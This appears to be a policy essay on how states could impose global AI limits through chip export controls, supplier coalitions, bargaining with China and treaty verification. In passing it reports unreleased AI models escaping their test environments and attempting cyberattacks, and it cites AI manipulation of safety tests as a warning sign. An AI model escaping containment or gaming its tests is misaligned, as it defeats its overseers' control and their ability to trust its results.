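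To get more chips, a Tier 2 company had to meet strict security standards, reduce its reliance on Chinese suppliers and win approval from four US government departments. It could then install up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. American companies that wanted general permission to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and three-quarters in Tier 1 countries overall, with no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country.

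According to CSIS, the stated aim was to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the most advanced models, with the line set at 10^26 operations of training compute. The cap would not quite have ensured this. A country that put 50,000 H100s into a single training run, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of full speed, would have crossed the line in about 58 days. In practice, it would have divided the chips among many companies, most of them running existing models for customers. The framework made large training runs outside the inner circle unlikely and conspicuous, but not impossible.

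The framework also set no limit on the size of models that American developers and companies in Tier 1 countries could train at home. The Carnegie analysts identified three aims: keeping control of powerful AI, promoting American exports, and gaining leverage over countries that might otherwise side with China. CSIS likewise describes a policy for stopping chips from reaching China while American companies expanded abroad. These aims were about advantage and security, and none involved limiting AI development in the leading countries. Because the framework left the leading developers alone, it would have done little about the dangers of their most advanced systems.

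It did show how unevenly a coercive order affects its followers. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained, because they had needed a licence for any advanced chip and could have bought some without one. Malaysia would have lost heavily. Its data centres were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, many of them for Chinese tenants. India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the top tier. CSIS warned that countries which had accepted American controls on China might view the controls differently once they were targets themselves. It thought a group of them might build a modest AI industry of their own using openly published models, which the framework exempted.

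None of these reactions had time to develop. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. At about the same time, it agreed a series of deals in the Gulf. TBPN Digest's *Tim Fist on the Nvidia China H20 chip saga* (2025), a summary of an interview with a technology policy researcher, gives a reported figure of 500,000 chips a year for the United Arab Emirates, about a quarter of them for the Emirati company G42. G42's share of about 125,000 chips a year would be more than double what the framework's basic cap allowed the whole country over three years. The United States still had the power to impose the limit, but its new government thought it could get more by selling.

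The Carnegie analysts predicted that smugglers would move from one country to the next, and that officials who tired of chasing them might end up with something like the tiers again. The administration moved in that direction in November 2026. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes a new rule that targets overseas data centres renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces how what Washington tries to control has also expanded, from chips to chipmaking machines and cloud computing and then, in 2026, to foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

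### Throttling in exchange for a slowdown

All these controls deprive China of something, but none is tied to a demand. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib want to use the same power to strike a bargain. They published their proposal in October 2026. By then, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and several unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

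In *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China, by restricting the chips its developers depend on, to get a deal that binds both sides. Under that deal, the United States would give up the throttling and China would slow down.

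This position is less hawkish than it may sound. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that the rational American response to China's progress was to collaborate. In 2026 they still want a mutual agreement, but they now think China needs a push to accept one.

A simple bargaining example shows how the two claims fit together. The invented numbers represent how good each outcome is for each government.

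| Outcome | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, and China keeps its present access to chips | 50 | 50 |
| Both race, and the United States throttles China | 30 | 55 |
| Both slow down under an equal ceiling | 45 | 65 |
| Both slow down, and China stays second for good | 25 | 70 |

Without a threat, China prefers racing (50) to either the equal ceiling (45) or permanent second place (25). If it believes the alternative is a throttled race (30), it will accept the equal ceiling but still refuse second place. The United States would most like China to accept permanent second place, but if it insists on that, it gets a throttled race instead and ends up with 55 rather than 65.

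China also has to believe both the threat and the promise to lift it. That requires throttling to be worth more to the United States than the present race but less than a mutual slowdown, as it is at 55. If Chinese retaliation lowered that value to 45, the United States would be worse off carrying out the threat than letting the race continue, so China could ignore the threat. If the value were 68, the United States would want to throttle China even after a deal, so China would have no reason to make one.

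It is hard to say whether American policy is inside that range. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* identifies Beijing's restrictions on rare earths as the main constraint on Washington, and these restrictions lower the value of throttling. The administration is also divided. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spent months pressing for the November rule while President Trump's courtship of Xi Jinping delayed it. But many Americans value holding China back for its own sake. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which did much to start the debate in September 2026, called for a slower pace but also, NDTV notes, for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". That proposal is very close to the deal Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse.

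Early signs support them on this. Beijing rejected Amodei's call, and the state newspaper *China Daily* dismissed it as a bid for profit. On the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer said that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. *alesziegler's quick takes*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone with no stake in the negotiations, suggests that China is as unlikely as the United States to accept a subordinate position, and that a deal setting an equal ceiling for both is more plausible.

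Whether a limit would keep China in second place depends on how negotiators write it. Suppose American systems stand at 100 on some scale of capability and Chinese systems at 80. A common speed limit of 10 points a year would keep China 20 points behind for as long as the agreement lasted, a position Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse. A common ceiling of 110 would let China draw level, but the United States would have to give up its lead. A threat might help bring China to the table, but the United States would still have to choose between these limits.

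### How much there is to throttle

The plan also works only if throttling hurts the country it targets. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese analysts privately admit their AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, because domestic factories cannot make enough advanced ones. Chinese officials publicly insist that they have no interest in American chips. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, co-host Aqib Zakaria estimates that in October 2026 China had chips of its own design equal to about a million H100s and could rent almost another million in Thailand, Malaysia and other parts of Southeast Asia, while the United States had more than 30 million. By that rough count, which leaves out American chips inside China, ending the rentals would remove nearly half of China's computing power.

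Some analysts doubt that the United States needs a threat. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too, so the United States could probably regulate on its own and keep its lead. The estimate is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible, so a leader's restraint may slow others a little without coercion. But it would not cap what China eventually builds, which a global limit would have to do.

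Domestic politics may still lead the United States to combine restraint at home with coercion abroad. The Hindustan Times article reports that some Chinese policy analysts expect American politicians who slow their own companies to impose a matching slowdown on China's, because opponents would otherwise accuse them of handing China a victory. That would at least bind both countries, which the Diffusion Framework never did, but China would have had no say in the terms.

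Goldstein and Salib's bargain requires more discipline than that. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US technology controls as between two paths, deal-making with China and robust enforcement. The bargain requires both, because Washington has to keep the controls tight enough to worry Beijing and be willing to loosen them once Beijing agrees to a slowdown.

The United States also cannot fully throttle the chip supply alone. It can stop the sale and rental of American-designed chips fairly quickly, but China's future supply depends more on the machines it uses to make its own, above all the immersion lithography systems that print circuits onto silicon. China imported about 90 of these a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk, and at that rate it could approach the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. The main supplier is ASML, a Dutch company,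 so a threat to cut off the machines is far stronger if the Dutch government joins in.

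## A coalition of chip-supplying states

Besides the Netherlands, Washington would need help from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, which each control something that chipmakers can't easily buy elsewhere. If these four and the United States agreed on AI limits, they might be able to impose them together, though none could alone. That would take agreement among five governments, all on fairly good terms, instead of nearly two hundred.

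### The smallest sufficient group

In the three-state example, the large state paid 40 for a good worth 60 to it. Suppose the large state's benefit falls to 35, perhaps because its share of the world economy has shrunk or a new government takes the risk less seriously. The good is still worth 25 to the middle state and 15 to the small one, for a total of 75, but now no state will pay the 40 alone.

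If the large state pays 30 and the middle state 10, the large state comes out 5 ahead and the middle state 15. Together they form what political scientists call a k-group, the smallest group of states that can supply the good and still each come out ahead, where k is the number of members. Olson's privileged group is the case where k is one. Snidal similarly regarded hegemonic stability as a special case of international cooperation. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can outlast a hegemon's decline, but they thought Snidal had defended the point badly, and they built a different model to support it.

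The two states still have to agree on how much the middle state pays. Both gain if it pays between 5 and 25, so they have a range of 20 to bargain over. The middle state can also hope to pay nothing, because the small state could be the partner instead.

| Net gain | Large pays 30, middle pays 10 | Large pays 30, small pays 10 | Payments of 19, 13 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large state | 5 | 5 | 16 |
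| Middle state | 15 | 25 | 12 |
| Small state | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| All three | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The middle and small states would each prefer that the other pay. Each therefore has a reason to commit early to not paying, for instance by promising its exporters that it will never restrict their sales. If both do this, the large state would have to pay 40 for something worth 35 to it, so nobody gets the good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a subgroup has its own collective action problem, and resentment of the many outsiders who pay nothing can make it worse.

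### Leading jointly

Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, modelled this kind of bargaining for the world economy after 1945. The actors are the United States, the European Community and Japan, and the good they can provide is a stable and open world economy. Each can follow, which costs nothing, or lead and split the cost equally with any other leader. The United States can also act as hegemon and pay the full cost. The good exists if there is one hegemon or at least two leaders.

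Each actor's benefit is ten times its share of the rich countries' combined output. One state can supply the good alone for 4.2. Two states acting together must spend another 2.4 on negotiating and monitoring each other, which brings the total to 6.6, or 3.3 each.

| Net gain | United States | European Community | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, United States pays alone | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1960, United States and Community share | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
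| 1975, United States pays alone | −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1975, United States and Community share | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 1960 the United States would have liked to share the cost, but the Community had no reason to help while the United States gained from paying alone. By 1975 the American share of output had fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, and paying alone was no longer worthwhile. The Community then had to choose between a gain of 0.2 from leading and no gain.

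Sharing leadership was therefore a stable outcome in 1975. Doing nothing was also stable, because a state that leads while the others follow loses 2.1 and gains nothing. Hausken and Plümper conclude that joint leadership is more fragile than hegemony, and they expect a gap between the two while the old leader and its followers argue over how to share the burden. They place that gap in the early 1970s, when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. A similar gap in AI could be dangerous if developers kept building more powerful systems while governments argued.

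Even when cooperation is easier, actors can still disagree about who should lead. When Hausken and Plümper lowered the cost of the good to 2.4 and assumed that negotiating was free, any two of the three actors could form a stable pair. The Community would net 2.3 as a leader but 3.5 if Japan took its place, so the dispute was now about which two should lead rather than whether to lead.

They chose these costs rather than measuring them, so the model's resemblance to postwar history is only weak evidence for it. The model also failed to predict how readily Japan helped to manage exchange rates in the 1980s, which they think American pressure may explain. The important assumption for chips is that any two of the three actors are enough to supply the good. When they required all three, they found that the good would probably not be supplied if its costs were high. A coalition in which every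 member holds something indispensable faces the same difficulty.

### Narrow and deep, or broad and shallow

Governments also have to keep an agreement going. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models states that repeatedly decide whether to contribute. A leader chooses which states to include and how much effort to demand from each. A member that shirks saves effort, but the others then stop contributing for several rounds.

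In the model, a given effort is equally burdensome for every state, but a large state's effort produces more of the good. A small state that drops out loses little of its own output and avoids the whole burden, so small states leave first as the leader demands more. The leader can therefore demand more only by accepting a narrower coalition.

Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of worlds in which the other states had a combined size of 2, and increased the leader's size from 0.65 to 1. In worlds with a few states of varied sizes, the effort the leader demanded rose from 5.04 to 7.40, while the combined size of its partners fell from 1.25 to 1.09. In worlds with many small states, the effort rose only from 1.80 to 2.86, and the partners' combined size fell from 0.88 to 0.64. On this account, a strong leader will tend to gather a small group and demand a lot from its members, and the few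 states that make chips could form such a group.

The trade-off appears only if the leader is limited in how far it can tailor its demands to each member. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that if the leader could set a separate quota for each country, every country would join. They set this aside as unrealistic because most international agreements use general rules. Separate quotas are more realistic for chips, because the Netherlands would restrict lithography machines and South Korea would restrict memory, and no common percentage would make sense for both.

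A greater difficulty is that the leader must be willing to stop supplying the good when a member cheats. If the Netherlands quietly resumed sales, the matching punishment would be for the United States to let its own laboratories exceed the limits temporarily. That would endanger Americans too, so the Dutch would have good reason to doubt the threat. The coalition therefore needs a punishment that mainly harms the member that cheated.

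### Safety for everyone, chips for members

Critics of hegemonic stability theory pointed out in the 1980s that many supposed public goods are not public. John Conybeare argued in 1984 that free trade is not a public good, because a country can shut particular foreigners out of its market. Gowa, who was more sympathetic to the theory, also recognised that states can exclude outsiders from many of the benefits of cooperation.

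AI limits combine the two kinds of good, since suppliers can withhold chips but not safety. Let S be what the safer world is worth to a state, A what access to advanced chips is worth to it, and R what it gives up by accepting the limits. If only members can buy chips, then

**a member gets S + A − R, and an outsider gets S.**

If one state's decision hardly changes the world's level of risk, the state gets about the same safety benefit, S, whether or not it joins. It therefore joins when access to the coalition's chips, A, is worth more to it than what it loses through restraint, R, whatever it thinks about safety. Suppose it loses 12 through restraint. If access is worth 20, it joins and gains 8, even if its government dismisses AI risk. If it can buy nearly as good chips elsewhere and access is worth only 8, it stays out, even if it values safety at 15. A coalition's prospects are therefore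 better if it controls almost the whole chip supply.

The assumption about S fails for a country that could build a dangerous system itself, because the world is less safe if that country stays out. The coalition would most want such a country to join, but such a country is also the most likely to have its own chips.

Stone and colleagues found that when a leader can exclude others at little loss to itself, every state contributes, and that larger leaders have a stronger preference for exclusion. In their model, however, an outsider gets nothing, whereas a country without access to chips would still benefit from the lower risk. They also explain why a leader may hesitate to exclude anyone. After the Second World War, the United States opened its trading system widely because it wanted its allies to be strong against the Soviet Union. Similarly, Washington may worry that a country it cuts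 off from American chips will turn to China for AI.

Exclusion also costs the states that impose it. If a Dutch company stops selling to an outsider and a Japanese competitor takes the order, the Netherlands loses the sale while the outsider still gets its machine. When enforcement is expensive, it becomes a public good itself, a point Hausken and Plümper take from Gowa. Each supplier would prefer that the others refuse to sell, so the suppliers need an agreement among themselves before they can put pressure on anyone else.

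### Who can block what

The United States and its partners the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control virtually every critical step in chip production, according to *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* by Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer. Chung also writes that the United States has about ten times as many advanced AI chips as China.

An AI chip usually begins as a design by an American company such as Nvidia. A factory, in most cases one of TSMC's in Taiwan, prints the design onto silicon in many layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. Immersion lithography machines, an older type that shines deep ultraviolet light through water, print coarser layers. Other machines coat, etch and inspect the silicon. Japanese firms are especially strong in the very pure chemicals this work requires. The processor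 also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly.

| Step | Main companies | Governments that would have to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Design of leading AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion lithography | ASML and Nikon | Netherlands and Japan |
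| Coating, etching and inspection tools | Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Japan and the United States |
| Light-sensitive chemicals for the finest layers | JSR, Shin-Etsu, Tokyo Ohka | Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States |

Making a chip requires every step, so refusal at any one step can stop production. But where companies in two countries can do the same job, both governments have to refuse. The Netherlands alone can keep EUV machines from a buyer, but South Korea can't cut off memory if Micron, an American company, keeps selling it. The table leaves out Chinese companies, which already do some of these jobs, though less well. Wherever a Chinese company does one well enough, no coalition can use that step against China.

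The foreign direct product rule lets Washington block some of its partners' exports itself, because their factories depend on American technology. Washington still needs the partners' customs officers and export licensing offices, and companies that report suspicious orders.

The vetoes also take effect at different speeds. A country that can't buy finished chips or memory runs short within months, but one that can't buy lithography machines can keep using those it has. Without the manufacturer's parts and engineers, these machines gradually become less reliable.

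In principle, the partners could use these vetoes on the United States. American AI companies depend on TSMC's factories, which depend on Dutch machines, so the Dutch government could slow American AI within a few years by withholding those machines. Doing so to an ally would be extraordinary, and Washington could retaliate because ASML builds some of its light sources in California. But the partners have some bargaining power if they want the limits to cover American laboratories as well as Chinese ones.

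### How the Netherlands and Japan joined the controls

These states have come closest to using their vetoes together over chipmaking machines. The American controls of October 2022 covered these machines as well as AI chips. American toolmakers lost orders immediately, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling.

Much of the coordination with the Netherlands and Japan came after these controls, although the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes the controls as coordinated with both countries. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 but didn't publish its terms. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither country's rules named China. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China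 since 2019, after American lobbying.

The United States acted first, bore a cost, and then asked the others to contribute. This resembles the large state that pays 30 and looks for a partner to pay 10, with two differences. The United States could use its own export law to pressure its partners, and the good was a lead over China, which its partners valued less than it did.

Their contribution was real but limited. Chung reports that China can still buy older immersion machines as long as it doesn't use them for advanced chips. Some industry experts, he reports, say these machines are good enough to make Huawei's AI chips, which would make the restriction ineffective. He wants a ban on selling China any immersion machine that can make reasonably modern chips. Such a ban would lose ASML a lot of business. The Netherlands would bear most of that loss while the whole group benefited, so Olson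 would have expected the Dutch not to go that far.

Chung also warns that partners may not trust the United States if it treats export controls as something to trade. Washington suspended one of its export rules for a year in return for China's suspending controls on rare earths. Partners may fear that they will give up sales to China only for Washington to exchange the results for a concession that benefits Americans alone. He thinks Washington has to stay focused on a threat its partners share if it wants them to pass on sensitive intelligence. Allies would need at least as much reassurance before joining a coalition for AI limits, because they would be giving up more.

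### Pax Silica

*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of how great powers manage economic crises, argues that a few states acting together as a "group hegemon" need both combined power and an institution to shape their behaviour. For AI chips, the closest thing to such an institution is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025.

According to VOA (2026), Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the founding declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The State Department said the signatories wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure, and did not intend to isolate any country. By spring 2026, the group had eleven signatories.

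The Atlantic Council thinks the United States chose members for what each could add. Japan and South Korea make chips, and Australia has minerals. Israel and Britain have niches in chip design, and Sweden makes telecommunications equipment. India has engineers, while Singapore is a regional hub for American technology companies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates bring energy and money. In return, members get help buying American AI products. The group was also less inclined than the Biden administration to withhold the most advanced AI from partners. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part without signing.

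In June 2026, 35 countries signed a second declaration, on the opportunities of AI. The National, an Emirati newspaper, lists 21 members of Pax Silica by then, including the European Union and the Netherlands but not Taiwan. Helberg told the meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The dangers he mentioned were threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity. He also announced Pax Pass, a scheme to speed members' shipments of AI-related goods through Panama. That month, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. The State Department saw no contradiction between the two policies.

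Ten countries signed the third text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. It uses "super intelligence" (SI), the American administration's official term for AI since September. The full text, published by Tulsa Today, includes a note saying that for some participants the phrase means artificial intelligence.

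The signatories agreed on two things they should protect. One is sensitive technology, defined as anything essential to SI supply chains whose theft, transfer or misuse could threaten the members' economies or security. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and data networks. They also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation
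- adoption of SI in important industries
- cooperation across the SI supply chain
- safe harbours and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of SI.

These texts are meant to secure supply and promote economic growth. The November declaration does not cap training compute, require members to restrain their own developers, or provide for data centre inspections. None of the reported aims of the two earlier declarations is to limit AI either. Pax Silica could achieve all its aims and still leave the world with more advanced AI, built faster and in more places.

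The Chinese government objects to the group anyway. When asked about the November signing, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in SI, according to VOA.

### Turning a supply coalition into one that limits AI

Pax Silica would need different members to impose AI limits. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed in November, so the declaration doesn't bind the only maker of EUV machines or the main maker of AI chips. Taiwan could follow the same rules without signing the declaration, which might be easier for governments that don't recognise it as a state. Qatar did sign, but its membership adds little to the group's power to withhold chips.

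Members would also need to commit to limits on AI itself. For instance, they could sell advanced chips only to data centres that report large training runs, let inspectors check them, and keep every run at or below an agreed ceiling. South Korea would attach the same conditions to its sales of memory, and the Netherlands to its sales of chipmaking machines. The United States would have to apply them to American companies too, since otherwise its partners would be giving up sales to protect an American lead.

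Some members might not object to a ceiling on the largest training runs, since it would affect only a handful of developers, and a Gulf state that wants data centres for running existing models could still have them. But these countries joined for growth and access to American technology, so a government that proposed limits would be changing the coalition's purpose after the others had committed to it.

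Parts of the November declaration could help a coalition limit AI. Its signatories already want to cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technology, and they include misuse among the dangers they want to prevent. A working group on security could start with shared lists of chip buyers and later take up reporting on training runs. A second agreement among the chip-supplying states alone would probably be quicker, and Pax Silica could remain a broad, shallow organisation.

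### Pressure on states outside

Once the suppliers agree, they can try to bring in everyone else. Chung proposes a larger coalition modelled on the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. It would join the American arrangement with the Netherlands and Japan to an existing semiconductor group made up of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It would then add Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia. Members would use common lists of banned goods and share intelligence on smuggling. His aim is to keep China behind, but the same organisation could enforce a limit on everyone.

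Some opponents of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) have proposed a more ambitious version. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for the United States or China. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to nonmembers and restrict imports of their AI services. A country that kept developing the forbidden systems would face sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a milder precedent, since its members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

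Whether such pressure succeeds depends on how large the coalition already is. Suppose accepting the limits would do a country 20 units of harm, and losing all its foreign supplies of AI chips and services would do it 40. If coalition members provide a share s of those supplies and the country can't replace them, exclusion does it 40 × s units of harm. The country joins when 40 × s > 20, which means that members provide more than half of its foreign supplies.

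| Members' share of its AI supplies | Cost of exclusion | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | No |
| 40% | 16 | No |
| 60% | 24 | Yes |
| 90% | 36 | Yes |

A coalition that starts at 20 per cent may stay there because other states have no reason to join, but one that starts at 60 per cent can grow quickly because each new member makes exclusion more harmful to the states still outside. Dozens of middle powers without chip industries would start near the low end of this range, while the five main chip states would start near the high end.

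The middle powers therefore cannot have much effect on the United States or China without the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Those four would lose a great deal of trade by cutting off their biggest customers. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to threaten its chip supply. A coalition that included the United States would avoid that problem, but it could limit American AI only if the American government agreed.

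## The case that limits need the consent of rivals

A coalition of chip suppliers would subject China to limits it had no part in setting. Many people who want global AI limits think such limits will last only if the leading state's main rival agrees to them.

Imposing limits "without a treaty" could mean doing so without a signed legal text, without the rival's consent, or without an international body to run the scheme. A scheme can lack one of these and still have the others. The Dutch and Japanese governments consented to join the American controls on chipmaking machines under an understanding with no published terms. The AI Diffusion Framework was a long legal text, but it was purely American and China never agreed to it. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow had a text and the rival's consent, but each side verified the other's compliance instead of relying on an international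 body.

### Cooperation without a hegemon

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane made the classic argument against relying on a dominant state. He accepted that American power had helped to create the post-war economic institutions but denied that they needed American dominance to survive.

Keohane started from the Coase theorem in economics. According to the theorem, people whose actions harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law settles who is liable, everyone is fully informed, and bargaining costs nothing. Governments have none of these conditions. Keohane thought international institutions were useful because they provide a little of each. Their rules define a breach, their reports show governments what the others are doing, and their regular meetings make each new agreement easier to reach. These institutions can enforce very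 little. Governments mostly follow the rules because others will remember a breach the next time the government that committed it wants something.

Hausken and Plümper's model shows how lower bargaining costs can make joint leadership more worthwhile. In their figures for 1975, the United States and the European Community spent 2.4 on negotiating and monitoring out of a total cost of 6.6, and the Community gained only 0.2 by helping to lead. If an institution halved that 2.4, each would pay 2.7 instead of 3.3, and the Community's gain would rise to 0.8. If bargaining costs rose from 2.4 to 3, each would pay 3.6, and the Community would do better to let the project fail.

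Keohane wrote mainly about rich market economies, most of them American allies with many interests in common. He also thought institutions were easier to maintain than to create, so a leader still has a large role in creating them. The United States and China have no AI institution to maintain. His argument shows that cooperation is possible without a hegemon, not that a hegemon's limits would fail without a rival's consent. That stronger claim comes from people who have worked out what limits on AI would involve.

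### Rivals at the head of a coalition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that campaigns against building superintelligence, published the most detailed proposal in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

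They include both powers mostly because of timing. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Neither power can therefore stop dangerous AI by pausing alone. They think the two countries together have enough influence to bring in most other states and restrain the rest. The smallest sufficient group therefore has two members, and the second is the leader's main rival rather than an ally.

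The draft sorts new training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

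The ban would begin at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Diffusion Framework's threshold of 10^26. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already passed that limit with its V3 model, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Companies could keep running existing models but could not give them more than 10^23 operations of further training.

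To enforce these ceilings, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and move it to a declared, monitored facility. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small hidden cluster could break the reporting rule but would struggle to break the ban. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year.

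Under the draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of an executive council, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. The veto protects each from the other, but it also weakens inspection. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory, though refusing would itself be a warning sign. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, and the draft bans obstruction only of satellites and other remote sensing.

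States outside the agreement would get much harsher treatment. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines to make them, although outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If an outsider worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take further steps to disrupt the project. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. MIRI's plan therefore needs the same control over chips that a supplier coalition would need. The plan calls for China's consent, but members would coerce a country such as India if it refused to join.

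MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to wartime alliances between enemies. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Hitler. These examples show that states that deeply distrust each other can still cooperate. But most of those allies faced a visible military threat, while governments would have to act on AI before a catastrophe confirmed the danger. MIRI accepts that the AI threat is not yet as clear, and expects it to become clearer.

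### Making a breach detectable and costly

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that the two countries can restrain each other even if they agree only on the catastrophes they both want to avoid. Wagman is a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and she draws on her international work against financial crime, including a senior role at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards in that field.

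Wagman wants the two countries to negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing more AI research by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. She concedes that perfect verification is impossible, but wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of getting caught serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

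Her condition can be put as a formula. Let G be what a state gains from a breach that nobody detects, L what it loses if the other side catches it, and p the chance of being caught. Cheating brings an average gain of (1 − p) × G and an average loss of p × L, so the state does better to comply when

**p > G/(G + L)**

If G is 30 and L is 70, a 30 per cent chance of detection is enough. If G were 630, perhaps because a successful breach would bring lasting military superiority, the chance would have to exceed 90 per cent. This is a good reason to brake early, as Wagman proposes, because a state gains less by secretly taking one more step when the dangerous system is still far away than by secretly taking the last step.

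Critics doubt that p can be high enough. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump: "we don't have trust and we can't verify." McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that inspectors would need access to models, data and proprietary code, which competing countries are very unlikely to give. They expect the United States to lose its lead because it would comply while authoritarian governments cheated.

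MIRI's plan to count chips answers only part of this objection, because inspectors under its plan would also examine the code and data for medium-sized runs. The objection is serious, but it counts at least as much against limits imposed by a leading state. If American inspectors can't learn enough about a Chinese data centre with Beijing's consent, they will learn less without it. An American government that gave up on verification could still restrict chip sales, but it wouldn't know whether China was staying within a limit.

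### What China objects to

On 16 November 2026, Mao Ning of the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to the San Francisco Declaration, calling AI the common wealth of all humanity. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reports that she used the phrase 小圈子 ("small circles") for the groupings China opposes. The declaration sets no limits on AI, and the group behind it only protects its supply chains. Beijing would presumably object more strongly to a group that told Chinese developers to stop.

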